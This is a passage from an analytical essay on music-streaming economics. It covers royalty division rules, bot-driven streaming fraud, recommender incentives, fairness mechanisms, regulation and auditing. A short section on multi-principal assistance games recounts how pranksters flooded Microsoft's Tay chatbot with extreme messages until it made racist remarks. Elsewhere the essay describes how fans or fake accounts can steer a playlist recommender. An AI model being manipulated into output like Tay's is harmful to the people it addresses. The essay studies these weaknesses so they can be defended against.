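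User-centric payment also makes some exposure worth more than the rest. Replacing one of Ana's plays with a newcomer's song earns the newcomer 0.70 under user-centric payment, compared with 0.08 for replacing one of Ben's. Under pro-rata payment, either replacement earns her 0.14. A service that wants to raise newcomers' incomes under user-centric payment should therefore recommend them to people who listen little. The welfare rule $w(E_c)$ would not account for this difference, because exposure counts Ana's and Ben's minutes equally. If the aim is to support creators' incomes, the rule should use $w(R_c)$.

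Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero cite an estimate, based on data from 3,326 participants, that switching to user-centric payment would redistribute nearly €170 million a year on Spotify, mostly from mainstream to niche genres. They also cite work by Alaei and colleagues showing that artists whose fans play a great deal of music would earn less.

### What the theorems show

Pro-rata and user-centric payment both give each artist a popularity score and divide the royalty pool in proportion to the scores. An artist's score across all subscribers is the sum of the scores from separate groups of them, and an artist whom every subscriber plays twice as often as another scores twice as high. The 2023 paper proves that pro-rata is the only rule with these properties that also counts every play equally, whoever the listener is, and that user-centric payment is the only one that counts every subscriber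 equally.

Choosing between them therefore means deciding between treating plays equally and treating subscribers equally. *New methods to compensate artists in music streaming platforms* (Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero, 2025) proves that no rule can do both, even if the only other requirements are that scores add up across groups and that an artist nobody plays scores zero.

The 2023 paper gives two more arguments for user-centric payment. First, under user-centric payment, artists always get at least the money from subscribers who play nobody else. Pro-rata gives A only 1.4 of Ana's 7, so A and Ana could in principle do better by leaving for a service of their own. Second, under user-centric payment, a subscriber who changes what she plays can't change any artist's income by more than her own payment, which limits what an artist gains from asking fans to stream an album while they sleep.

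Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero (2026) later found an argument for pro-rata. In *Monotonicity in streaming problems*, they test five versions of the idea that scores should move in the same direction as plays. Pro-rata satisfies all five, while user-centric payment satisfies only one. For example, under user-centric payment, an artist with 10 of a light listener's 20 plays gets 3.5, but an artist with 30 of a heavy listener's 100 plays gets only 2.1.

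Pro-rata loses part of its advantage when we look at income, because the properties apply to the scores. Suppose a service's only subscriber goes from playing two artists 5 times each to playing them 10 and 90 times. The first artist's pro-rata score doubles, but her income falls from 3.5 to 0.7, as it would under user-centric payment.

A third rule divides each subscriber's money equally among all the artists the subscriber played, regardless of how often. Economists call it the Shapley rule, after a standard way of dividing the gains from cooperation. It suits generated music badly because an uploader can take a larger share by spreading tracks over more names. If Ben plays Vera and an uploader, each gets 3.5, but if the uploader spreads the same tracks over nine names and Ben plays them all, Vera gets 0.7.

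### A rule that makes bots unprofitable

Ghosh, Neoh and colleagues (2025), in *Fraud-Proof Revenue Division on Subscription Platforms*, look for a rule under which fraud doesn't pay. Their proposal, ScaledUserProp, resembles user-centric payment but takes a larger cut from people who listen little. Measure money in subscription fees, let $T_u$ be subscriber $u$'s total plays, and let $\alpha$ be the fraction of revenue that goes to creators. The rule first finds the number $\gamma$ for which

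$$\sum_u\min(\gamma T_u,\,1)=\alpha n.$$

It then divides a fraction $\min(\gamma T_u,1)$ of each subscriber's fee among the creators she played, in proportion to her plays. With 10 plays by Ana, 90 by Ben and $\alpha=0.7$, $\gamma$ is 0.04. The service passes on 4 of Ana's fee of 10 and all of Ben's fee of 10, so A gets 4 and the uploader gets 10.

To see the effect on fraud, suppose 1,000 people each pay 10 and play 300 tracks a month. An uploader adds one bot, a fake subscriber run by software, which pays the same fee and plays the uploader's tracks 3,000 times.

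| Payment rule | The bot's plays earn | Profit after the 10 fee |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-rata | 69.4 | 59.4 |
| User-centric | 7 | −3 |
| ScaledUserProp | 10 | 0 |

Ghosh and colleagues prove that under ScaledUserProp no number of fake subscribers can earn their owner more than their fees. They compare it with the other rules on these properties:

| Property | Pro-rata | User-centric | Shapley | ScaledUserProp |
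|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake subscribers never make a profit | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paying real subscribers' fees to steer their plays never makes a profit | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Splitting the same plays among several names never helps | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| An artist never loses by gaining plays while nobody else does | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Spreading the same plays more evenly over listeners never lowers income | Yes | No | Yes | No |

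ScaledUserProp has the same guarantees as user-centric payment, but its payments per play differ less between artists. In the example, A earns 0.40 per play and the uploader 0.11, compared with 0.70 and 0.08 under user-centric payment. ScaledUserProp was also the most even of the three fraud-proof rules in tests on the listening histories of about 583,000 people, with 27 billion plays, especially when creators get well below 100% of revenue. Some unevenness is unavoidable in a fraud-proof rule. Ghosh and colleagues prove that any rule that limits how much payments per play can differ, whatever people listen to, leaves room for fraud.

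The guarantees depend on every account paying the full fee. A bot on a free, advertising-funded account costs less, and someone who hijacks a real subscriber's account pays nothing. The rule also does nothing about generated music that real people play, which Ghosh and colleagues deliberately leave aside.

The guarantee about splitting is also limited, because it takes the number of plays as given. An uploader can still collect extra plays by using several names if the recommender gives each name a minimum amount of exposure.

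### Generated songs with no listeners

Between 2017 and 2024, Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, used bots to play songs that were mostly AI-generated. *Music Streaming Fraudster Gets 18 Months in Prison After Using Bots, AI* (Cowen, 2026) reports that Smith pleaded guilty in March 2026 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud. In October a court sentenced him to 18 months in prison. *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (Cooke, 2026) reports that prosecutors had wanted a term closer to four years.

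Smith collected about $8.1 million in royalties with up to 10,000 accounts at a time and hundreds of thousands of songs. His bots made 80.9 million plays in one month of 2023, according to WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026). If 10,000 accounts made them, each averaged about 270 a day, which a person could match by leaving music on for thirteen and a half hours. Spread over 200,000 songs, the plays average about 400 per song. Without a generator, Smith would have needed far more plays of each song, and a sudden rise in plays of an unknown song is easier to notice.

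Novaknown's *Flagged as Abuse in 2018, Michael Smith's AI-song Bots Kept Getting Paid* (2026) describes how a distributor flagged Smith's streams as abuse in March 2018, yet the royalties continued for six more years. Ghosh and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why such cases are hard to find. Under pro-rata payment, identifying the small group of artists who could be profiting most from fake subscribers is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. This is a worst-case result, so a service can still catch careless fraud.

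Under pro-rata payment, royalties for fraudulent plays come out of other artists' shares. If a service paid for every play, the fraudulent plays of generated tracks that Deezer describes would take roughly 1 to 2.5% of its royalty pool. Artists have little legal recourse against the service itself. Law360's *Spotify Beats Rapper's Bot-Streaming Royalty Suit For Good* reports that a federal judge in California permanently dismissed the rapper RBX's suit against Spotify for failing to stop bots. The judge found that Spotify had no duty to protect artists from other people's misconduct, and rejected the claim that it enforced its fraud rules selectively in favour of popular acts.

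### A defence of pro-rata, and its price

Yu (2026), in *On click-fraud under pro-rata revenue sharing rule*, argues that a service can keep pro-rata payment if it detects fraud well enough. Suppose a fake account costs 11, including 1 for the bot software, and adds 7 to the pool. If real subscribers average 300 plays, each play earns about 7/300, and a fake account needs more than 471 plays to cover its cost. In Yu's model, no artist gains from fraud if the service catches every fake account that exceeds this number of plays.

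If detection is weaker, some artists cheat, but the total number of fake plays stays limited because each one lowers the value of the rest. The limit can still be high. If fake accounts can make 3,000 plays undetected, total plays in the model can reach almost 16 times the genuine number. Honest artists would then lose about 84% of their income, even counting the fees that the fake accounts add to the pool.

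Yu points out that fraud can also raise the lowest artist income, because the artists with the fewest genuine plays are the ones who cheat. That would be a poor reason to tolerate fraud where the least-played "artists" are thousands of generated profiles with one owner.

A service could mix the two rules, paying a fraction of the pool pro-rata and the rest by the user-centric rule. In this example, fraud would be unprofitable only if the pro-rata part were at most about 6% of the pool, so the mixture would be almost entirely user-centric. Pro-rata payment depends on good detection, and a service that can't detect heavy bot use should change how it pays.

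### Minimum-stream thresholds

Under a 2023 reform, Spotify excludes tracks with fewer than 1,000 plays in the past year when it divides the royalty pool, so their share goes to the other tracks.

The threshold makes it less profitable to spread bot plays thinly across many tracks. A million bot plays over 10,000 tracks give each track 100 plays and earn nothing. But Smith's songs, at 400 plays a month, would have qualified within three months. Yu finds that a low threshold leaves fraud unchanged, because the cheating artists already exceed it. A slightly higher one can lead them to buy just enough plays to qualify, which leaves every artist worse off, including the cheats. Yu doesn't analyse much higher thresholds. The model also treats each track as a separate artist, so it can't show how the threshold affects someone who chooses how many tracks to upload.

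The threshold also changes which recommendations help musicians. In the earlier example, 200 folk guitarists with 900 plays each earned nothing. If the recommender divided the same 180,000 plays among only 180 of them, each would reach the 1,000 plays needed to qualify. At 0.4 cents a play, each qualifying track would earn $4 for the year, while the other 20 guitarists would get no plays and no income. Sharing exposure equally is sometimes the worst way to support incomes. A service that wants artists to earn money from equal exposure should lower the threshold for those it has verified are real.

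### Why a cheaper track tempts the service

The company that runs the recommender is a principal too, and it wants to keep more of its revenue. Listeners limit this to some extent by cancelling if the music gets worse. Within that limit, a service that cares about cost would maximize

$$F_{\text{service}}=\sum_u S_u-\mu\sum_u h_u\sum_i\pi_u(i)\,k_i,$$

where $k_i$ is what an hour of track $i$ costs the service and $\mu$ is how much satisfaction it will give up to save one unit of money.

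When the royalty pool is a fixed share of revenue, the second term hardly matters, because the service pays out the same total whoever gets the plays. But the service has a financial reason to favor some tracks when they come with a discount that it keeps.

In Spotify's Discovery Mode, artists and labels choose tracks to promote in places such as radio and autoplay. They pay nothing in advance, but Spotify keeps 30% of the recording royalties those plays earn. If a play normally costs 0.40 cents in recording royalties, Spotify saves 0.12 cents on each promoted play. Suppose the established band's song has a match value of 0.90 and a discounted song has 0.88. The discounted song is more profitable unless a satisfied play is worth more than 6 cents to Spotify. A subscriber who pays $10 and plays 300 tracks brings in only about 3.3 cents a play.

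Discovery Mode can help a musician who has no money for advertising, since she pays only when people listen. But she can end up earning less if her competitors join too. Suppose ten musicians each get 100 plays and earn 40 cents. If one joins and her plays rise to 150, she earns 42 cents. If all ten join, each gets 100 plays again but earns only 28 cents. None of them would gain by leaving alone, because under the same rule she would fall to about 65 plays and 26 cents.

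Critics compare this with payola, the old practice of paying radio stations to play records. *Spotify Payola Class Action* (Levine, 2026) describes a lawsuit that accused Spotify of letting labels and artists pay for places in "personalized" playlists that it markets as neutral. Spotify says that Discovery Mode doesn't buy plays or affect editorial playlists, and that it discloses the programme. Levine reports that by July 2026 a federal judge had sent the dispute to individual arbitration and permanently dismissed the class claims. The parties have not settled, and the ruling doesn't decide whether Discovery Mode misleads listeners.

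Commissioned music raises the same issue without any artist asking for promotion. In a 2025 article for *Harper's Magazine*, the journalist Liz Pelly reported on an internal Spotify programme called "Perfect Fit Content", through which the company filled mood playlists with inexpensive tracks from production companies. When earlier reports appeared in 2017, Spotify denied creating fake artists and said that it licenses its music and pays royalties on all of it. That response is compatible with Pelly's account, since a track can come from an outside company, earn royalties and still cost Spotify less than competing tracks. Spotify acknowledges that the cost of content may influence its recommendations.

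This preference would be hardest to notice in background music, where listeners rarely check who plays on a sleep playlist and tracks have similar match values. A generator can also make such tracks for almost nothing, and a service that had commissioned them from musicians could later replace the musicians with software.

Small changes to songwriters' royalty terms can be worth a lot of money to a platform. In March 2024 Spotify reclassified its US Premium subscription as a bundle of music and audiobooks, for which American rules allow a lower songwriting rate. Boles (2026), in *Spotify kept $592m via audiobook bundling, column says*, relays an estimate from the trade publication The Ankler that Spotify kept about $592 million this way in roughly two and a half years. Hypebot's *Spotify and The MLC Both Score Wins in Latest Royalty Ruling* (2026) reports that a ruling in the lawsuit by the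 MLC, which collects these royalties, left Spotify's earlier victory intact for now. The Ankler expects a royalty case that starts in February to decide whether Spotify keeps the advantage. The lower rate applies to all songs, so it gives the recommender no reason to favour particular ones, but it makes any promise to put songwriters first harder to believe.

### Services that sell generated music themselves

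In May 2026 Spotify and Universal Music Group, the largest record company, announced a tool that will let Premium subscribers make AI covers and remixes of songs by artists who agree to take part. Subscribers will pay extra for it, and participating artists and songwriters will share the revenue. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify and Universal Music Group strike landmark deal to let fans create* reports that all Spotify users will be able to play the results. The companies gave no price or launch date.

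Spotify describes the tool as "grounded in consent, credit, and compensation" and says the income will come on top of what artists already earn. The income may well be additional for artists who take part, but it can't be for everyone if people play the remixes instead of other music. Suppose Iris joins and Vera doesn't. When a listener spends ten minutes on a remix of Iris's song instead of Vera's album, Vera loses that listening time and gets no share of the new revenue.

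In *Is Spotify Guarding Against One Type of AI Market Distortion While Monetizing*, Kołodziej (2026) objects that Spotify fights fake streams while inviting users to make artificial versions of songs, and expects the benefit to go to songs that were already popular. The comparison with fraud is unfair in one respect, since real people will choose to play the remixes. The worry about popular songs is more convincing, because fans are most likely to remix songs they already know.

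Spotify will also have to decide how its recommender treats these tracks. It has said that it doesn't promote AI-generated music in its algorithms, but the May announcement presents the tool as a new way to drive discovery. A company that sells the tool gains from recommending what people make with it, as Google would from recommending music made with Lyria. If services exclude outsiders' generated tracks but recommend those made with their own tools, they will have difficulty defending the exclusion as protection for musicians.

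### Paying for training data

Artists whose recordings train a generator could get a fixed fee, a royalty that depends on how much their music contributed, or both. Existing licences, where there are any, are mostly flat fees for whole catalogues or genres, according to Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *What's a Credit Worth*. They propose a contract that pays creator $j$

$$f_j+\rho_j\,\hat a_j\,\pi,$$

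where $f_j$ is the fixed fee, $\rho_j$ the royalty rate, $\pi$ the generator's revenue over the period, and $\hat a_j$ an estimate of how much the creator's catalogue contributed to what the generator produced.

The estimate is noisy, so a high royalty rate exposes musicians to luck. Zhang and colleagues measure how informative it is by

$$I_j=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\hat a_j,a_j^*)}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat a_j)},$$

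where $a_j^*$ is the true contribution. With ordinary random errors, $I_j$ is 1 for a perfect estimate and 0 for a useless one. The recommended royalty rate is $I_j$ divided by the creator's aversion to risk, within limits of 0 and 1. Someone with a risk aversion of 2 would get a rate of 50% if the estimate were perfect.

To test current estimates of each artist's contribution, the researchers trained an audio generator on 22 artists' catalogues, then retrained it 22 times, leaving out one artist each time. They took the change caused by leaving an artist out as that artist's true contribution and compared it with the scores from two standard attribution methods. The methods ranked the artists about equally well, but their scores differed in scale by a factor of about a thousand, so they would produce very different royalties. With either method, the estimate was precise enough for royalties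 to beat a fixed fee for at most one of the 22 artists. In a second test, on melodies and harmonies by 100 artists, it was precise enough for none of them.

For the typical artist in the audio test, the signal was about a twentieth as strong as the noise. That gives an $I_j$ of about 0.05 and a royalty rate of about 2.4% for the creator in the example. If the signal were as strong as the noise, the rate would be 25%. The experiments used small catalogues, so they can't show how well attribution would work for a commercial generator. For now, though, the evidence better supports a flat fee.

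Two features of the model limit what artists can expect from it. First, a company that only wants to maximize profit always prefers a flat fee, even with perfect attribution, because musicians demand extra money for bearing the risk of royalties. The model includes royalties only if someone also wants payment to reflect contribution. Second, the fee only has to match what a creator could earn by refusing, so the company can pay less as generated music takes more of the creator's exposure. Suppose Vera could earn 100 a month independently. If other musicians license their work and the resulting generator cuts her independent income to 60, an offer of 60 is enough to make her sign.

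### Could money replace exposure?

If payments could make up for lost exposure, the recommender could serve only listeners, and the service could pay creators what it owes them in cash. Ana would always hear what suits her best. This would work well for a session musician who records background music to order, since she mainly wants to be paid.

Money is a worse substitute for listening time when the musician is a newcomer. In the earlier example, the newcomer earned 4 cents from getting half of Ana's hour, and Ana lost about 2 cents' worth of enjoyment. Suppose the half hour also gave the newcomer a 1% chance of winning a fan who later spends $20 on her concerts. The half hour would then be worth 24 cents to her, and a 4-cent payment would replace only a sixth of that. The service could pay the full 24 cents, but someone would have to provide the money. If the newcomer got the half hour,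 the established band would lose little more than its 4 cents in royalties, because Ana already knows its music. These numbers are invented, but the small video creators described earlier did gain many more followers from extra exposure.

None of the payment rules above could provide such compensation in any case, because they all pay by plays, and a musician whom the recommender never shows may get no plays. A payment that didn't depend on plays would need a list of eligible musicians, and an uploader with a thousand invented names would apply a thousand times. An arts fund that examines each application could check a few hundred musicians, but it could hardly check everyone who uploads a song.

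When generated music dilutes artists' income, money is a better remedy for established artists than for newcomers, because established artists already have an audience. User-centric payment, which divides each subscriber's fee among the artists that subscriber plays, would keep other people's background music from reducing their income. Training fees could add something for those whose recordings were used to train the generators. Newcomers would still need some help from the recommender itself to find listeners.

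## Who sets the weights, and how outsiders can check them

If newcomers need listeners and not just money, someone has to decide how much satisfaction listeners should give up for them. At present the streaming service sets that weight alone, and it has a stake in the result. Strauss and colleagues point out that platforms don't disclose how they optimize their algorithms. Other procedures would give musicians, listeners or governments a say.

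### Fairness concerns as voters

Social choice theory studies how to combine several parties' preferences into one decision, for example by voting. Robin Burke of the University of Colorado and his collaborators apply it to recommenders. *Dynamic Fairness-aware Recommendation Through Multi-agent Social Choice* (Aird, Farastu and colleagues, 2023) describes their system, SCRUF-D, which represents each fairness concern with a small program called an agent. The agent measures how well recent recommendations have met its concern, on a scale from 0 to 1. It also estimates how open a particular listener is to the music it promotes and scores tracks.

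Suppose a music service has agents for three concerns. Newcomers should get 10% of recommendations but have had 5%, so their fairness score is 0.5. Every list should include a local artist, but only 40% have included one, so the score is 0.4. Women should get 30% of recommendations and have had 27%, so their score is 0.9. When Ana opens the app, the system holds a lottery in which each agent's chance is proportional to its unfairness (1 minus its score) times the square of its fit with Ana.

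| Concern | Unfairness | Fit with Ana | Unfairness × fit² | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.320 | 70% |
| Local music | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.054 | 12% |
| Women artists | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.081 | 18% |

Local music is furthest behind, but Ana rarely plays it, so the system will probably promote it to someone else.

If the newcomers' agent wins, it gives newcomers' tracks a score of 1 and all others 0. The system then combines these scores with the recommender's match values, using weights of 0.25 and 0.75, as Aird and colleagues do in their loan example.

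| Track by | Match value | Agent's score | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 0.76 | 1 | 0.82 |
| Established band | 0.90 | 0 | 0.68 |
| Vera | 0.86 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Jazz trio | 0.84 | 0 | 0.63 |

The newcomer goes to the top of Ana's list. The system records this, the newcomers' fairness score rises a little, and the next listener's lottery uses the new score. Once all three scores reach 1, listeners get the recommender's own list unchanged.

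Keeping a running record has a practical advantage over FairRec's approach of planning everyone's lists in advance. *Exploring Social Choice Mechanisms for Recommendation Fairness in SCRUF* (Aird, All and colleagues, 2023) points out that only some users show up, so a carefully balanced set of lists may never reach its whole audience.

The trade-off weight is still there, though. Weights of 0.25 and 0.75 have the same effect as adding a third of a point to every newcomer's match value, so the newcomer would have come first with a match value as low as 0.57. The voting rule matters just as much. The Borda rule gives each track points for its rank and ignores the size of the scores. With the same weights, it would put the newcomer last because the recommender ranked that track fourth, even though the match values were close.

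Some of these choices work badly when supply is unlimited. The simplest rule is to pick the agent with the lowest fairness score. Aird and colleagues warn that an agent whose score improves slowly can then be picked every time, leaving the others with no turns. A concern such as "every new artist should get some listeners" would have this effect if thousands of new profiles arrived each day, because its score would never recover.

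Borda also rewards near-copies. Suppose a band and a newcomer tie because two equally weighted ballots rank them in opposite orders. An uploader then adds ten generated tracks, which both ballots place just below the newcomer. The newcomer now has 21 points to the band's 11, and four of the generated tracks also beat the band. Ranked Pairs, another rule that Aird and colleagues tested, resists this kind of copying because it compares tracks two at a time and settles the clearest results first.

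### Whose votes they are

None of the agents represents a musician who can object. Aird and colleagues assume that one organization builds all the agents and that the agents aren't rivals. *Robin Burke on Social Choice for Fair Recommendations*, a commentary on an interview with Burke, notes that someone must still decide which concerns get an agent and how to measure them. It argues that the method makes the political part of fairness easier to see but doesn't settle it. I agree, and I think this is an improvement over a single number that nobody outside the company knows about.

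Choosing the concerns is hard because they can conflict even when they sound alike. If ten women and ten men share 100 plays and each group gets 50, the groups are equal even if one woman has all 50 of the women's plays. *Stairway to Fairness* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2025) found on three datasets that recommendations can be very fair to groups and very unfair to individuals. *Integrating Individual and Group Fairness for Recommender Systems through Social Choice* (Aird, Stefancova and colleagues, 2025) pursued both aims together and found that individual fairness rose with fairness to some groups but fell with fairness to others. A service that adds an agent for individual musicians should check which groups lose from it.

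The method also takes work to set up. *Aggregating User Preferences while Ensuring Equity, Diversity, and Inclusion using Graph Summarization* (2026) left it out of its comparison because including it would have meant designing and calibrating a separate measure of each concern for each of the paper's four datasets. Burke's group developed the method with Kiva, a non-profit that lets people fund small loans. Kiva's mission includes financial inclusion, so it has less reason than a streaming company to tilt the vote towards its own income.

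### Bargaining, listener settings and law

Musicians could negotiate the weight instead. More than 28,000 artists have signed the Union of Musicians and Allied Workers' "Justice at Spotify" campaign, so they have some organization to build on. But bargaining tends to favor whoever can do the most damage by leaving.

In the example of Iris, Jonas and Kim, a floor of $f$ plays for each artist leaves $90-0.7f$ satisfied plays. Suppose that if talks fail, artists get no floor and withdraw enough music to cost the service $d$ satisfied plays. A standard model of bargaining, due to John Nash, multiplies what the two sides gain from a deal and picks the floor that maximizes

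$$f\,(d-0.7f).$$

The solution is $f=d/1.4$, where $f$ is the floor in plays for each artist and $d$ is the number of satisfied plays the artists can deprive the service of. If they can deprive it of 7, each gets a floor of 5 plays, and if they can deprive it of 14, each gets 10. Newcomers can deprive it of almost none, so they would have to rely on stars and large labels to bargain for them. Listeners need a representative too, or the other parties could agree on a floor that harms listeners.

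Listeners could also set the weight themselves, with a slider for how far the recommender may depart from their best matches to help lesser-known artists. The advantage is that the person who bears the loss agrees to it, but most of the benefit goes to other people. In the earlier example where one more listener leads Vera to make better music for 1,000 fans, that listener gives up 0.1 and gets back at most 0.0002, so she will leave the slider at zero unless she cares about Vera or the other fans. The default setting would also decide most of the outcome, so it would still matter who sets it.

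Legislators can set a floor directly, as France does by requiring radio stations to play a minimum share of songs in French. Such a law has democratic backing and applies to every service equally, but it suits a broad category such as language much better than a personal recommendation. Parliament can't decide how many plays Vera should get, and a fixed percentage may be out of date before anyone amends it.

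A sensible arrangement would have representatives of musicians and listeners agree on a published limit on how much satisfaction listeners may lose. Engineers would choose the method, and listeners could set a lower limit for themselves.

### One system with several principals

Researchers on AI safety study a more general version of this problem. An assistance game is a model in which an AI system tries to help a person while learning her preferences from her behaviour. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) extends the model to several people with different preferences, and mentions recommenders as a case. The system observes each person's behaviour and then tries to maximize the sum of their rewards, so each person has a reason to mislead it.

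Suppose Ana and Ben share a playlist at work, and the recommender sets its share of jazz to the average of what they play. Ana wants 60% jazz and Ben wants 20%, so if both play the mix they want, the playlist will be 40% jazz. If Ana instead plays nothing but jazz, the average rises to the 60% she wants. Fickinger and colleagues show that, for a widely used family of learning methods, a person can quickly calculate how to misrepresent their preferences in this way.

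A better formula won't fully solve this. Allan Gibbard proved that if everyone has a best strategy under a rule whatever the others do, the rule must let one person choose, restrict the choice to two outcomes, or pick at random between rules of these kinds.

Fickinger and colleagues find a way around the theorem by making people live with what they demonstrate. Each person then maximizes

$$\beta R(\text{own behaviour})+R(\text{what the system does}),$$

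where $R$ is her reward and $\beta$ is how much the direct consequences of her own behaviour matter to her. When $\beta$ is large enough, lying costs more than it can gain. In a vote with three people and three options, the share of possible preferences that left room for manipulation fell from a third at $\beta=0$ to a ninth at $\beta=1$.

Ordinary listening is harder to fake, because Ana would have to sit through songs she doesn't want to hear to mislead her own music app. Bots don't have to listen, and neither do people who leave a muted phone playing overnight. Creators' reports can also be easy to falsify. If a musicians' panel ran the newcomers' agent and reported a fairness score of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the agent's chance in Ana's lottery would rise from 70% to 81%. An independent body should therefore calculate the scores from the logs.

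Incomparable scales are a problem in both settings. Maximizing the sum of people's rewards assumes that one person's unit of reward equals another's. SCRUF-D assumes that a fairness score of 0.5 is equally bad for newcomers and for local music, which Aird and colleagues call a somewhat strong assumption, though weaker than comparing fairness with revenue. If the service raised the target for newcomers from 10% to 20% of recommendations, the newcomers' score would drop from 0.5 to 0.25 even if nothing changed for any musician.

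The theory is less help when one person can pose as many principals. Fickinger and colleagues discuss Tay, a Microsoft chatbot released in 2016. Within a day, pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks by sending it extreme messages in extreme numbers. Requiring people to give something up to demonstrate a preference addresses the exaggeration, but the paper doesn't focus on the numbers. Its model assumes that the number of people is fixed and known, whereas an uploader of generated tracks can invent artists at will. SCRUF-D helps here because it gives votes to concerns, so new profiles bring no new votes, though they could still collect the help meant for newcomers.

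The operator also has its own interests in both cases. Tay's makers wanted it to sound like a normal person, while many users wanted to be entertained. In the formal model, however, the AI system has no interests beyond those of the people. A streaming company that saves money on certain tracks decides how to weigh everyone's interests while having a stake in the result, and no voting rule among the other parties can correct a term that the company later adds to the recommender's objective.

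Music is easier than the general case in some respects. Ana and Ben usually listen separately, so the service doesn't need to compromise between their tastes. Mistakes are small and reversible, and every creator's exposure can be measured in listening time. But music is also harder because any exposure one musician gains comes from another, whereas several people who share a household robot might all benefit from a cleaner kitchen.

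### What creators learn about their exposure

A musician whose songs don't appear in recommendations rarely finds out why. In *Why didn't more people see it?*, Varasteh and Burke (2026) tested whether a simple model could explain a song's exposure. They trained three recommenders on data from 24,631 Last.fm users, produced a list of ten recommendations for each user, and calculated the share of lists that contained each song. They then trained the simple model to predict that share from features such as the song's popularity, its release year and how energetic it sounds.

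The second model accounted for 87 to 88% of the variation in exposure among songs. For two of the three recommenders, popularity alone explained about 60 to 70%. The third relied more on whether a song resembled others the listeners had played. Energy, release year and the absence of vocals contributed almost nothing.

An honest explanation would give Vera little to act on, because the features a musician can control barely mattered and the ones that mattered were up to the platform or other listeners. Varasteh and Burke argue that such an explanation is still useful, because it can replace rumours about the algorithm and show that low exposure needn't mean poor music. It would also give musicians evidence to use in negotiations.

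The 87% probably overstates how well this works for unheard songs. Several features are averages over the people who received a song, and Varasteh and Burke set them to zero if nobody did. The second model can therefore recognize a song with no exposure partly from the fact that it had none, though popularity doesn't have this problem. They reply that they aim to describe exposure, not to predict what would change it, but a musician with no exposure most needs that prediction. The study also tested research models, and no musicians have yet tried the explanations.

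### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, requires online platforms to state the main parameters of their recommenders in their terms and conditions, in plain language. Platforms must name the most significant criteria, give the reasons for their relative importance, and explain any options users have to change the parameters. Small companies are exempt. This comes close to requiring a service to explain its trade-off weight, but the service doesn't have to publish the weight's value or figures on who gets how much exposure.

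The law also requires a service to give users a statement of reasons when it restricts the visibility of something they supplied because it is illegal or breaks the service's terms. If a service demotes a song under a rule against generated music, the uploader may be entitled to learn the grounds and whether the decision was automated. Vera gets no such statement if the only reason is that her match values are too low. The requirement has an exception for deceptive, high-volume commercial content, which might cover an uploader with a thousand invented artists.

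Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have further duties once the European Commission designates them, as it did YouTube. They must pay for yearly independent audits, give approved researchers access to data on certain risks to society, and offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling. That version protects listeners' privacy but could hurt lesser-known artists, because the obvious substitute for profiling is to recommend the most popular music to everyone.

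It is less clear how far the law covers other music services. The law defines an online platform as a service that stores and publishes information at users' request. YouTube fits that definition well, but a service whose catalogue is licensed from record labels fits it less obviously. When musicians deliver songs through a distributor, the distributor rather than the musicians may count as the user with a right to reasons.

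### Fans who promote a song themselves

Musicians and fans can act before they have a formal say. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, tested what happens when fans each add the same new song to one of their playlists. They used a public version of a model that Deezer has deployed to recommend songs that continue a playlist, and trained it on a million playlists by American Spotify users.

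The song's position in the playlist made a large difference. Small groups did best by putting it directly after the playlist's least popular song. Nearly half of the tracks in the data appear in only one playlist, so the model has almost no other evidence about what should follow them, and one added song can outweigh that evidence.

The researchers measured amplification by dividing the share of other people's playlists for which the model recommends the song by the share of playlists the fans changed. The table also shows the resulting share of playlists.

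| Playlists changed | Amplification, random position | Amplification, after the rarest song | Playlists that get the song |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 200 | 0 | 23 | 0.5% |
| About 1,000 | 3 | 16 | 1.6% |
| About 2,000 | 4 | 11 | 2.1% |

At best, the model recommended the fans' song 40 times as often as an average song that appeared in equally many playlists. Larger groups did better by placing it just before a popular song. Fans need to know which songs are rare, but public play counts were a good enough guide. A group with 1% of all playlists achieved over 85% of the amplification possible with complete information, even though it used play counts from 2024 and the playlists dated from 2010 to 2017.

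Other people lost little. Even when fans controlled more than 3% of playlists, fewer than 15% of the song's recommendations replaced a song that would have suited the listener. The replaced songs came from all levels of popularity, so no single artist lost much.

This result shows how little effort it can take to influence a recommender. Adding one song to a playlist of 66 takes a fan almost no effort, so $\beta$ is close to zero and the model learns little about what the fan wants to hear next. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge that popular artists could use the same method, as could anyone who controls many playlists. The model couldn't distinguish an uploader's few hundred fake accounts from a few hundred fans. The experiment covered only one group acting alone, and if every fan club did the same, much of the advantage would presumably disappear. The test also used stored data, so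 it can't show whether listeners would have played the song or whether a live service would have detected the tactic.

### What an auditor would need to see

Outsiders can create accounts and record what a service recommends to them, but they can't see total exposure or the match values used to produce a list. Ekstrand and colleagues note that publishing the results of outside audits can pressure a company even without a legal duty. But an auditor needs access to internal records to answer the most important questions.

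An auditor could test whether a service favours tracks that cost it less by collecting 10,000 cases in which a cheap track and a normal one had nearly equal match values for the same listener. Without favouritism, the cheap track should rank higher about 5,000 times, give or take 100. If it ranks higher 5,300 times, chance is not a plausible explanation. The service could still hide a preference in the match values, so the auditor should also check whether listeners return to the cheap tracks as often as those values imply.

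| What the auditor needs | What would count as failure |
|---|---|
| The full objective, every weight and a dated record of changes | The service can't reproduce past lists from the stated rule, or has left out a term for cost |
| Live test results with margins of error, including for the worst-served tenth of listeners | Listeners lose more than the published limit |
| Exposure for each verified creator, including those with none | A claimed gain for small artists disappears when the auditor counts people instead of tracks |
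| Royalty costs, promotion deals and the service's own tracks | Cheaper tracks rank higher at equal match values |
| A random sample of excluded tracks, with appeals and their outcomes | More wrongly excluded musicians than the service reports, or appeals that nobody answers |
| A copy of the recommender for experiments | Adding a thousand invented artists with one owner sharply reduces real musicians' exposure |
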